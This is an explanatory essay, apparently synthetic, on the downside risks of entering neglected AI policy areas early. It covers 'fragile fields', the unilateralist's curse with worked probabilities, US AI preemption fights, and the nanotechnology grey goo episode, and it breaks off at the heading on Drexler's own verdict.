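# Downside risks of entering neglected AI policy areas early

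## Why acting first in a neglected field can do harm

A policy area is neglected when few people and little money are devoted to it relative to its importance. Entering early means arguing about it in public or to government before it has an established reputation, agreed proposals or settled coalitions. An early entrant can do unusual good because almost nobody else is doing the work, but there is also a downside risk, which is the chance that an action leaves the entrant's own cause worse off than if nobody had acted.

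Advanced AI policy was neglected for years, and people who cared about it disagreed over whether to press for laws. Some feared that clumsy first attempts would make it harder for better ones to succeed. Others replied that time lost at the start could not be recovered. From 2023, many legislators, companies and political donors entered the field, so both positions can now be compared with what happened.

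### What thinness magnifies

The usual case for entering a neglected area rests on diminishing returns. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* compares problems by scale, neglectedness, solvability and fit with the person choosing. Neglectedness counts in a problem's favour because the first workers can take the best opportunities. In a simple model, the benefit from a field grows with the logarithm of the resources in it, B = k ln R. The next unit of resources then adds k/R, so it adds twice as much in a field half the size. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports that 45 researchers listed AI governance as a field on Google Scholar in 2022, and more than 300 did three years later. Under the logarithmic model, one more researcher in 2022 added over six times as much as one more in 2025.

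The model of diminishing returns may well be wrong when few people are working on a problem. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* argues that there is less reason to expect diminishing returns in altruistic work than in a market, and that returns may even increase. For example, one lobbyist might achieve nothing on a bill that ten would get passed.

Mistakes do more harm in a neglected field partly because outsiders have little else to judge it by. A poor paper is easily overlooked among a thousand others, but if there are only twenty, it may be the only one a legislator's aide ever reads. In *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours accepts this as a drawback of its own advice to seek out neglected problems. According to its October 2018 announcement of the article, *New article*, the first few people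 in a field have a disproportionate influence on its reputation, on others' willingness to join, and on early decisions with path-dependent effects, which last because later steps build on them.

### Fragile fields

80,000 Hours uses the term "fragile fields" for the places where it expects accidental harm to concentrate. It gives six conditions:

- the field has no reputation or direction yet;
- feedback is too poor to show whether the work is succeeding;
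- experts have no consensus, the problem is hard to measure, and people judge it by who is involved;
- the work involves conflict with another group, which could use one person's mistakes against everyone in the field;
- uncovering or spreading sensitive information can cause harm;
- things are already going unexpectedly well, so a random shock is more likely to hurt than to help.

The article gives global health as an example of a relatively safe field because it is large, widely accepted as legitimate, and often has measurable results. It contrasts this with policy and strategy for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. This field "might be the very riskiest that we recommend" because its legitimacy is disputed, its reputation is unformed, success is hard to measure, and much of the work is coordinating groups with conflicting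 interests.

The article then describes six ways of doing accidental harm. The most obvious is a misjudgement that someone more competent would have avoided. The article's historical example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who found in 1847 that handwashing by doctors saved patients. According to the article, miscommunication and hospital politics gave him a reputation as a crank, and his colleagues dropped the practice for decades. Reputational harm spreads from one person to a whole field, as it did when prosecutors charged Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, with fraud in December 2022. He had presented his business as a way of earning money to give to good causes. Smaller cases are easier to cause. For example, a founder might pitch a half-formed idea to every likely donor, and those donors might then decline to meet the next person with a similar plan.

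Because people and money are limited, a project can also divert staff and donations from something better, and merely announcing it can deter a more capable group that assumes the work is already being done. Coordination also gets harder as the field grows, since each newcomer takes up existing members' time and reduces trust.

Acting first can also lock in a poor choice, and 80,000 Hours cites itself as an example. Early on, it promoted "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate, partly because the idea brought easy publicity. Many people still think this is its main recommendation, despite several statements to the contrary. Such lock-in is the end state of path dependence, where an inferior choice persists because changing it is too difficult.

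These claims are based on practitioners' experience, supported by anecdotes. The article includes no count of how often early entrants do harm, and clumsy starts that did no damage would produce few anecdotes.

### Kinds of lasting harm

Michael Aird's *Types of downside risks of longtermism-relevant policy, field-building, and comms work* is a list aimed more directly at policy. (Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future deserve great moral weight.) Aird wrote it quickly for a few research fellows and said it mostly collected existing ideas, so it is better evidence of what people in the field worried about than of what tends to happen. It includes all of the five harms below except backlash.

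| Harm | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Bad first impression, or poisoning the well | An impression so bad that audiences dismiss later and better advocates because of it | A group tells a committee to expect disaster within a year, and when the year passes quietly the committee stops inviting anyone who works on the subject. |
| Sticky framing | A way of naming and describing a problem that suggests who is responsible and what to do, and that outlives its usefulness | Campaigners call an inspection rule a "kill switch", and reporters keep the phrase after the bill has lost any power to shut a system down. |
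| Entrenched statute | A weak legal rule that survives because changing it costs too much | A law covers only machines above a certain size, and firms that built their compliance work around that size resist a better test. |
| Backlash | Opposition that an attempt at policy causes, beyond what the issue would have met anyway | A modest reporting bill alarms an industry that had ignored the subject, and its members begin to fight every bill that resembles it. |
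| Partisan identification | A position becomes a mark of belonging to one party | A presidential candidate makes the cause a slogan, and the other party's co-sponsors withdraw their names. |

These harms can occur separately. A statute can entrench a bad test without its sponsors losing respect, and an industry can organize against a bill that has support in both parties. Backlash becomes counter-mobilization when opponents acquire money, staff and a lasting programme. Backlash is the hardest of the five harms to establish, because doing so requires estimating how much opposition the issue would have met without the bill.

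Aird also lists risks that concern information and research more than politics. Publicity can draw reckless people to a danger, training or enthusiasm can speed up risky technology, and more attention of any kind dilutes the influence of those who arrived first. He quotes an overlapping list by Asya Bergal, which adds "taking up the space", meaning that later advocates may have to work through whichever project came first. The closest entry to backlash in either list is Aird's worry about attracting more players, which is much milder than an industry organizing to defeat a bill.

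### From a small specialism to a federal contest

Before 2022, few people worked on advanced AI policy. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, began funding AI safety in 2015 and concentrated on building institutions and training experts, according to its *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. *Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking so far* found that even in AI governance, relatively few people shared the foundation's focus on transformative AI. This was understandable, because the issues were speculative and lay beyond most planning horizons.

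OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and public attention to AI surged over the following year. In late 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI and the British government held an international summit on AI safety. The AI policy profession grew less abruptly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* shows faster growth from around 2023 in organizations doing policy, governance and advocacy, but a straight line still fits the years 2010 to 2025 well. It reports a total of 45 organizations with the equivalent of 489 full-time staff.

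State legislatures acted next, passing laws on subjects including algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and transparency, according to *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A smaller set of bills dealt with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. California's governor vetoed one, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a narrower successor, SB 53, in 2025. New York's governor signed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

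The federal response focused on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes express preemption, which a federal statute or regulation states explicitly, from implied preemption, which it does not. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws and called for a federal statute to preempt conflicting state rules. The only state law it singles out is Colorado's, on algorithmic discrimination, which is a reason to be cautious about blaming the federal campaign on advocates of frontier safety bills.

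Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that an order is not a statute, and neither is the White House framework of March 2026 or the statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. The commission relied on a theory of implied preemption. In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft in June that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The following month they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's requirements, including independent audits and incident reports, vary with the size of the developer. In exchange, the bill would bar states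 from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting.

Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited money to elect or defeat federal candidates, but may not give money directly to candidates or parties (Congressional Research Service, *Super PACs in Federal Elections*). According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), the cryptocurrency and AI industries' super PACs together spent $250 million on the November 2026 elections, and most of what they spent in competitive races backed losing candidates. Democrats won control of Congress, helped in some key races by voters' opposition to AI data centers, which *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) treats as the main AI issue of the campaign. On 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they were more protective than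 the federal one.

### The argument for holding back

The case against early entry has four premises:

1. In a thin field, single acts have large effects.
2. Those effects persist.
3. Early entrants who do not coordinate err in a harmful direction more often than a group would.
4. The expected harm exceeds what waiting forgoes.

The conclusion that would-be advocates should hold back depends on four assumptions. If single acts had small effects, other people's work would outweigh a mistake. If the effects faded, people could learn from a mistake without lasting harm. If uncoordinated entrants made no more harmful mistakes than a group, each could trust their own estimate of a project's value, and general advice to hold back would have little support. And if waiting did more harm than acting early, the risk would be worth taking. Aird and 80,000 Hours, the two sources of the worry, don't go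 as far as this conclusion. Aird writes that some policy work should "definitely" happen already, and 80,000 Hours worries about discouraging valuable projects.

A single act could have a larger effect when there were 45 governance researchers than when there were 300. By 2026, an advocate was one voice among many well-funded ones.

80,000 Hours gives plausible reasons why the effects of acting early could persist. Most people pay a field so little attention that they never revise their first impression, journalists draw on earlier journalists' work, and a stated belief attracts recruits who share it. These reasons apply more to reputations and ideas than to statutes. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits against its 2024 AI Act, Colorado replaced the act with a notice-based law. The privacy group EPIC, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, said the new law dropped "many important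 safety and testing requirements". The 2024 act did not last long enough to entrench anything, though the pressure that led to its replacement may last.

The argument that early entrants can do harm by mistake rests on the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning people can take a step alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. The risk is greater when people don't know which steps would help. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI grants, wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that funders could not tell which intermediate goals were "even net-positive to pursue". 80,000 Hours expects cautious people, who least need advice to hold back, to be the most likely to follow it. If so, the remaining early entrants would be the less careful ones.

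The comparison with waiting decides the matter, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose early entry succeeds with probability p and yields a benefit B, and otherwise does lasting harm H. Let W be the expected value of waiting and acting later. Waiting forgoes pB − W, so holding back is right when

(1 − p)H > pB − W.

In an invented example, acting now has an 80% chance of a benefit of 10 and a 20% chance of a harm of 30, so its expected value is 2. If an advocate who waits can still expect 5 later, waiting is better. If the policy window (the limited period in which a measure is unusually easy to pass) will have closed by then and waiting is worth only 1, it is better to act now, despite the risk. The value of waiting can even be negative, if less careful people take up the question in the meantime and do the damage themselves.

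## The unilateralist's curse and who decides to act

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) modelled the curse mathematically in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When each person in a group can act alone, the most optimistic one effectively decides for everyone, so bad steps happen too often even if everyone means well and nobody is unusually careless.

One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859, partly for hunting. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The animals multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

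### The model and a worked example

The model has N agents who share a goal and are considering the same act. None of them knows the act's true value, V. Each agent's estimate is V plus a random error, which is equally likely to be positive or negative and is independent of the other agents' errors. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero, and the act happens if at least one agent acts.

Suppose V is negative, so that the act is a mistake. An agent will still act if the error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, an agent acts wrongly with probability

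p = 1 − F(−V),

and at least one of the N agents does so with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and the act is bad by one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely estimates scatter, one agent alone acts with probability 0.16. Five agents all refrain with probability 0.84⁵, or 0.42, so at least one of them acts with probability 0.58. With ten equally cautious agents, that probability rises to 0.82 because there are more chances for someone to be wrong.

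The probability also depends on how bad the act is. With five agents, the chance that at least one carries it out is 95% if the act is bad by a tenth of a standard deviation, and 11% if it is bad by two. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the harm, is greatest at about one standard deviation. The proposals with the greatest expected loss are therefore ones that most people can see are bad, but that a sensible person might still misjudge.

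Bostrom and his co-authors took the idea from auctions, where the bidder with the most inflated estimate tends to win and overpay. They contrast it with Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a group's average judgement improves as the group grows if its members are right more often than not and err independently. If the five agents decide by majority vote, the bad act goes ahead only when at least three of them mistakenly support it, which has a probability of 0.03.

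The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one agent can block an act that needs everyone's agreement. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, for example, can veto a resolution. If five agents with vetoes independently judge an act that is good by one standard deviation, at least one will block it 58% of the time.

| Who decides | Chance that a bad act goes ahead | Chance that a good act goes ahead |
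|---|---|---|
| One agent | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five can act | 58% | 99.99% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |
| Any one of five can block | 0.01% | 42% |

The fear that one person will act alone is a poor reason to hand out vetoes. In the case of censorship, the post *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse* observes that a review board whose members can each suppress an article is as exposed to one person's error as a group of authors who can each publish it.

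### Three remedies

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity. If an agent cares about the common good and can act or block action alone, it should become less likely to do so, until the group can expect to act neither too often nor too rarely. In its simplest form, this means deferring to the group's judgement. They describe three ways of following the principle.

The obvious remedy for the unilateralist's curse is collective deliberation, in which the agents share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This can be slow, and the agents may not know who the others are. Sometimes sharing the information is itself the act in dispute, as when scientists disagree about whether to reveal a dangerous discovery. People may also still disagree after hearing the same facts.

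A Bayesian correction, which the paper calls the meta-rationality model, needs no communication. Each agent asks what the act would be worth if everyone else had declined, because the agent's own decision matters only in that case. If everyone else has declined, the agent's estimate is probably too high. The paper calculates how high an estimate should be before an agent acts, assuming the true values of possible acts are themselves normally distributed around zero, with the same spread as the errors. If only one agent can act, it should do so on any estimate above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations with two agents and to 1 with four.

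The correction blocks few good acts when the agents can apply it. Four agents who ignore it will carry out an act that is bad by one standard deviation about half the time. If they use the higher threshold, they will carry it out about 9% of the time, and will still carry out an equally good act 94% of the time. But each agent needs a rough idea of how many others could act and how reliable they are, as well as a single number for the project's value, which is seldom available for real projects. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculation.

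Under moral deference, agents keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest agent decide would reduce the chance of a mistake to that of one agent, because height is unrelated to optimism. More plausible rules are to follow existing laws and customs, or to hold a majority vote among those able to act. Agents who can't communicate could imagine such a vote and act only if they expect it to pass. The paper's example of successful deference is from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research until a conference at Asilomar settled guidelines the following year.

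### Do people behave like the agents in the model?

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses a result that Feddersen and Pesendorfer published in 1998 to show why perfectly rational agents would not simply act on their own estimates. For example, a scientist may be deciding whether to publish a risky paper that several colleagues could also publish. Her choice matters only if none of them publishes. If each colleague would publish after forming a favourable impression, their silence means that all their impressions were unfavourable, so she should stay silent too. But if everybody reasons this way, silence no longer reveals anything about the colleagues' impressions, and she should rely on her own again.

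Agents can reduce this risk by acting on a favourable impression only some of the time. In the post's example, fifteen agents have impressions that are right 75% of the time, and they consider publishing a harmful paper as bad as withholding a worthwhile one. Each should act on a favourable impression with a probability of about 15%. At least one of them then publishes a harmful paper 43% of the time, compared with 99% if all fifteen simply follow their impressions. However, a worthwhile paper goes unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote of the same fifteen agents would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so talking to each other works much better than careful private reasoning.

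*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers and AI researchers. Participants often imposed an outcome that looked only slightly better than the alternative on their own information, even when others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, and sometimes passed up choices that looked good. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted alone too often. Fear of blame reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. The experiments used hypothetical scenarios and economic games, and a lobbyist with a career to build may feel other pressures, but the results are better evidence than anecdotes.

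### Objections to the principle of conformity

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often take care of the problem. His example is a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher may well be too optimistic, but should still pass the molecule on, because the later stages of drug development exist to catch such errors. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such filter exists. He names rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups.

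Bostrom and his co-authors concede that, historically, it is "not at all clear" that universal conformity to the principle would have done more good than harm, because mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), admitted that the principle seems to tell Galileo to obey the Church, and called this embarrassing.

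"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several explanations for why acting alone seems to have worked well in the past. People may remember the lone actors who succeeded better than the more numerous ones who failed. Humanity may also have gambled on science and been lucky. Or past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone brought them closer to the right amount of independent action. The last two explanations lead to different advice. If it was luck, people should conform more from now on. If the bias was offsetting too much deference, and people are still too deferential, removing it would make things worse.

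*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people are still too deferential. Groups still punish dissenters, if only by withholding money and promotion, and better ways of doing things are hard to find. Its examples of people who did good by acting alone include Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis. 80,000 Hours also cites Semmelweis, but as a warning about clumsy communication. The essay concludes that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to the specific harm it would do.

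A list of heroes doesn't show how often lone action does good, but the model shows when the essay would be right. Suppose good and bad proposals are equally common. If a good one does as much good as a bad one does harm, letting any of five people act works as well as letting any of five block, and letting one person decide works better than either. If a good one does ten times as much good as a bad one does harm, letting anyone act works more than twice as well as letting anyone block, and also better than letting one person decide. Invention is often like this second case, because most failed inventions do little harm. But in the fragile fields that 80,000 Hours worries about, one failure may damage everyone's work.

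The model also assumes that people err independently, but members of a small field often don't. They read the same few papers and may depend on the same funder. If five people's errors were identical, they would act as one person, and a bad act would happen 16% of the time instead of 58%. Voting wouldn't reduce that 16%, because all five would vote the same way. One commenter on the essay describes a majority that takes its opinions from a single guru and treats everybody else as a unilateralist. He recommends that people form their own views but act on the combined views of several people.

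Shared bias is worse than random error alone. Suppose all five overestimate the act's value by one standard deviation, on top of their independent errors. An act that is bad by that amount then looks neutral on average. At least one of the five carries it out 97% of the time, and a majority approves it half the time. Conforming to the group's judgment does not correct a bias that the whole group shares.

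It is often unclear who belongs to the group. In their 2013 paper, Bostrom and his co-authors suggest a vote among those able to act, but note that this could be skewed because some people who decided long ago that the act was a bad idea never acquired the means to do it. In AI policy, a poll of organizations with lobbyists would leave out those that had decided against lobbying. A wider vote would include people who will feel the effects, though they may know less about the subject. The paper also notes that conformity helps groups that are already powerful to coordinate, which is not a benefit if the group is a criminal cartel.

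Whether an act is unilateral can depend on how one describes it. *Framing issues with the unilateralist's curse* (Zhang, 2020) discusses such problems. Suppose an employee of an advocacy group wants to warn a legislator about a danger, and her colleagues want to keep quiet. She is the lone dissenter in her office, but if most other groups already give such warnings, her colleagues are the ones departing from the majority view. She can't follow the advice to defer to the group without first deciding which group to defer to.

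Finally, the agents may not share a goal. Some of Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their objections were not neutral estimates of the public good. Likewise, an advocate has little reason to lower her opinion of a safety bill because the companies it would regulate dislike it, though their technical criticisms may still be correct.

Rivalry can also reverse the advice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the term "unilateralist's curse" to a race between AI developers. In its model, a developer that believes it is safer than its rival has more reason to race when the potential catastrophe is worse. This use is looser than the original, because the developers want to win as well as to avoid disaster. An advocate who expects someone clumsier to introduce a bill has a similar motive for going first, and may also misjudge which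 of them is clumsier.

### Introducing a bill and enacting one

Armstrong's point about filters matters a great deal for legislation. In most American states, a bill has to get through committees and two chambers before it reaches the governor. *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024) analyses projects that one party proposes and all the others must accept. The most optimistic party can propose a project but can't approve it alone, so the proposer's problem reduces to persuading whoever is hardest to persuade.

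Suppose a bill faces four such hurdles, and the people at each one misjudge it 16% of the time, independently of the others. A bad bill would clear all four less than once in a thousand attempts, while a good bill would fail about half the time. The original curse therefore matters little for enactment, and the greater danger is that someone blocks a good law.

Requiring several approvals for a bill offers less protection in a neglected area. If the committee, both chambers and the governor's office all rely on the same two or three experts, a poor technical definition may get through all four almost as easily as through one. Some official acts also need only one person. A president can issue an executive order, and a governor can veto a bill that both chambers have passed, as California's governor did with SB 1047.

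Introducing a bill is different because in most legislatures a single member can do it, just as one organization can give a committee a bad briefing or one donor can pay for a media campaign. The curse applies strongly to these steps because nobody else has to agree. Most of the lasting harms of early entry can also begin at this stage, except an entrenched statute, which requires the bill to pass. A bill that dies in committee can still discredit its supporters, spread a misleading name for the problem, alarm an industry or associate the cause with one party.

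*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* applies the model to campaigning on behalf of AI systems that might deserve moral consideration. In its opening example, ten organizations with the same aims each have a 90% chance of judging correctly whether to make the subject a national political issue. Nine correctly decide to wait, and the tenth goes ahead. The chance that at least one of the ten judges wrongly is 65%. If outside critics and each organization's own staff first looked for flaws in its plan, and this cut the error rate from 10% to 3%, that chance would fall to 26%. Requiring at least two organizations to act together would reduce the risk by about as much, even at the original error rate.

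The essay also argues that if several groups all expect to campaign eventually and disagree only about timing, a group that moves long before the others should take this as evidence that it is moving too soon. This evidence is weaker if the others are waiting for money or staff, or have never considered the question.

A single mistake may do more damage in a small field, where each person has more influence, but there are also fewer people to make one. In the worked example, having two agents instead of ten lowers the chance of the bad act from 82% to 29%. But the count should include everyone able to act, and a journalist or legislator can draw attention to AI policy without ever having worked on it.

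Partial restraint leaves much of the risk in place. If five of the ten agents hold back and the other five carry on, the chance of the bad act falls from 82% to 58%. The five who carry on may also be the less careful ones. The principle of conformity works best when everyone follows it, which is hard to arrange in a field that newcomers can enter without permission.

### A lobbyist, a legislator and a funder

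A hypothetical lobbyist wants to warn a state committee that advanced AI could soon cause a catastrophe. Several other groups could ask for the same meeting, but none has. His judgement on such questions is right 80% of the time, and before thinking about this idea he would have given it a 50% chance of helping. His own favourable verdict raises that to 80%. If he learns that an equally reliable colleague independently considered the idea and rejected it, the chance falls back to 50%, and a second such rejection lowers it to 20%. But if the other groups have nobody in that state, their silence isn't evidence either way, and the chance stays at 80%. He could find out why they haven't asked by phoning them, which is little effort compared with the harm a bad first meeting could do.

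A state legislator has drafted a bill that would require safety tests for certain AI systems. She knows her definition of those systems is crude, but expects the committees to improve it. Her reasoning about the statute resembles that of Armstrong's drug researcher, and it is sound if the committees have good independent advice. But her bill is public. A molecule that fails in a laboratory rarely attracts opposition, whereas opponents can start organizing against a bill on the day she introduces it, and may remember the first draft long after she has amended it. She can reduce this risk by circulating the draft privately to critics as well as allies.

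Someone who abandons an AI bill can protect her own state's debate and the reputation of the people she works with, but she can't stop legislators elsewhere from raising the subject or introducing a careless bill. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a careless AI bill in a given year, at least one would almost certainly do so.

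The third case is a foundation that pays for most of the work in a small field and is considering a grant for a public campaign. If the applicant has no other source of money, the decision rests with one judge, who will make the usual mistakes in both directions. If the foundation lets any one of five programme officers reject a grant, it will turn down many good projects, and a majority vote would serve it better. If four other foundations could also pay, the unilateralist's curse returns, because the applicant needs to persuade only the most optimistic of the five. A funder that hears of four earlier refusals should find out the reasons before it says yes. Asking the groups it already supports would be less informative, since they have a reason to say what they think it wants to hear.

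## Bad first impressions and the grey goo episode in nanotechnology

A clumsy first act does lasting harm only if people remember it and hold it against whoever comes next. Anyone who claims that early advocates poisoned the well in this way has to show three things:

- the field lost standing, such as money, appointments or access to officials;
- early advocacy caused the loss, so the field would have done better if its first advocates had kept quiet or spoken differently;
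- later advocates paid for it, although they had a better case.

A field whose central idea turns out to be wrong may lose all its standing without anyone having poisoned the well.

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, is a useful test case because one of its founders believes his own frightening phrase, "grey goo", did this kind of damage, and the people involved left a detailed written record.

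### From a popular book to a public scare

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for general readers, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", robots about the size of bacteria that would join molecules into almost any stable object, including copies of themselves. Assemblers that could move about, feed on living matter and copy themselves without a built-in limit might multiply until they destroyed whole ecosystems, a scenario known as grey goo.

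Drexler later explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that he had included the grey goo scenario because he worried readers would be so taken with the benefits, such as curing cancer, that they would ignore the dangers.

Many scientists disliked Drexler's ideas long before grey goo became notorious. *Will Small be Beautiful* (McCray, 2005) describes a 1991 article in *Science* that called him "the apostle of nanotechnology" and reported scorn as well as praise from other researchers. One critic called his work "nanoreligion", and others complained that he was drawing attention, and possibly money, away from laboratory researchers. Politicians were more welcoming. In June 1992 Drexler told a Senate subcommittee that building things molecule by molecule could make manufacturing cleaner, and its chairman, Al Gore, was enthusiastic.

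During the 1990s Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, built support for a federal research programme without relying on Drexler's more extravagant claims. But officials borrowed Drexler's ideas when they needed to excite Congress. In 1998, for example, President Clinton's science adviser, Neal Lane, spoke to a House subcommittee about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea McCray traces directly to Drexler. Clinton announced the programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, in January 2000.

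Three months later Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He described self-replicating assemblers as a threat to humanity and urged a halt to the research. Joy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology, and supporters of the initiative feared a public reaction like the one against genetically modified food. No such reaction came in time to affect the initiative's funding. That autumn Congress approved about $465 million for it, 72% more than the government had spent on nanotechnology the year before. McCray found no direct evidence that Joy's concerns had influenced the debate in Congress.

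### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering a new form of carbon, was one of the initiative's most persuasive advocates before Congress. In September 2001 he attacked the idea of assemblers in a *Scientific American* article, "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots", answering "never" to the question of how soon such robots would appear.

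Smalley argued that a robot arm adding one atom to a structure would also have to control all the atoms around it, with an arm for each, because they affect how the new atom bonds. The arms would have to work in a space about a billionth of a metre across, and their fingers would be too fat to fit because they would be made of atoms too. The fingers would also be too sticky, because the atom being moved would cling to them instead of dropping into place.

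Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003. That December, *Chemical & Engineering News* published the full exchange of four letters, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Nanotechnology*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers that handle single atoms. His machines would hold whole reactive molecules and bring them together in the right position. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, don't need such fingers. He asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review.

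Smalley addressed the comparison with enzymes. He argued that because enzymes work in water, a machine that relied on them couldn't make anything unstable in water, or a crystal of silicon or steel. He said a machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler answered that he meant a small factory, with conveyors and positioning devices under computer control, rather than a cell or a swarm of robots. Mechanical positioning would replace the water and random motion of ordinary chemistry, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. He referred Smalley to his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would certainly produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He said he had seen no convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably.

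This was a real scientific disagreement that only experiments could have settled. But Smalley ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston and read 30 of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of the children were deeply worried about them.

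Drexler's previous letter had said that his factories would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Smalley replied to the chemistry of that proposal, but his closing attack was on the "self-replicating mechanical nanobot" of the 1986 book. This is the most direct example in the record of an early impression getting in the way of a later argument. Smalley's own first impression of the book had been very different, and he wrote that reading it in 1991 had started his work in nanotechnology.

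### What Congress removed and what it kept

President Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* on 3 December 2003, two days after the exchange appeared. An earlier version had called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's later name for his proposal, was technically feasible. The final version called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without outside direction, as when water freezes into crystals.

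An article of early 2004 in The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, argued that this late change made the study useless, because chemists had already achieved self-assembly. The article was sympathetic to Drexler, but it contained a damaging detail. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for nanotechnology companies, had told a reporter that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The group's president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked people who saw a conspiracy in the change. He also said that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions", a remark reproduced in Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*. (Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for advanced technologies.)

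Congress was much more willing to keep provisions on speculative dangers. The act requires a study of whether nanotechnology needs standards or guidelines, including for self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. It also requires the programme to consider the possibility of artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". Representative Brad Sherman had sponsored a committee amendment on "nonhuman intelligence", according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House*.

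The House had debated the bill for almost three hours in May. *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (American Institute of Physics, 2003) reports that the discussion centred on possible effects on society. Representative Ralph Hall said that some concerns seemed closer to science fiction (Congressional Record, 2003), but he still wanted researchers to examine possible problems openly from the beginning, because public distrust had already harmed nuclear power and genetically modified food. Congress therefore ordered a study of how to handle self-replicating machines, but dropped the one that might have shown whether anybody could build Drexler's version.

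A National Research Council committee took up the dropped question anyway. In *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the council's review of the federal programme, the committee quickly found self-assembly feasible and then chose to examine more ambitious manufacturing as well. It described a wide gap between what scientists could foresee and the popular image of cheaply building computers or houses from molecules, but it didn't call the idea impossible. According to Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the committee found no experiments that could support predictions of how reliable such systems would be, and recommended doing some. Drexler had got something like the independent review he had asked for. But around 2009, Adam Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that no federal research funding had yet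 gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even for the experiments the committee had recommended.

### Drexler's own verdict

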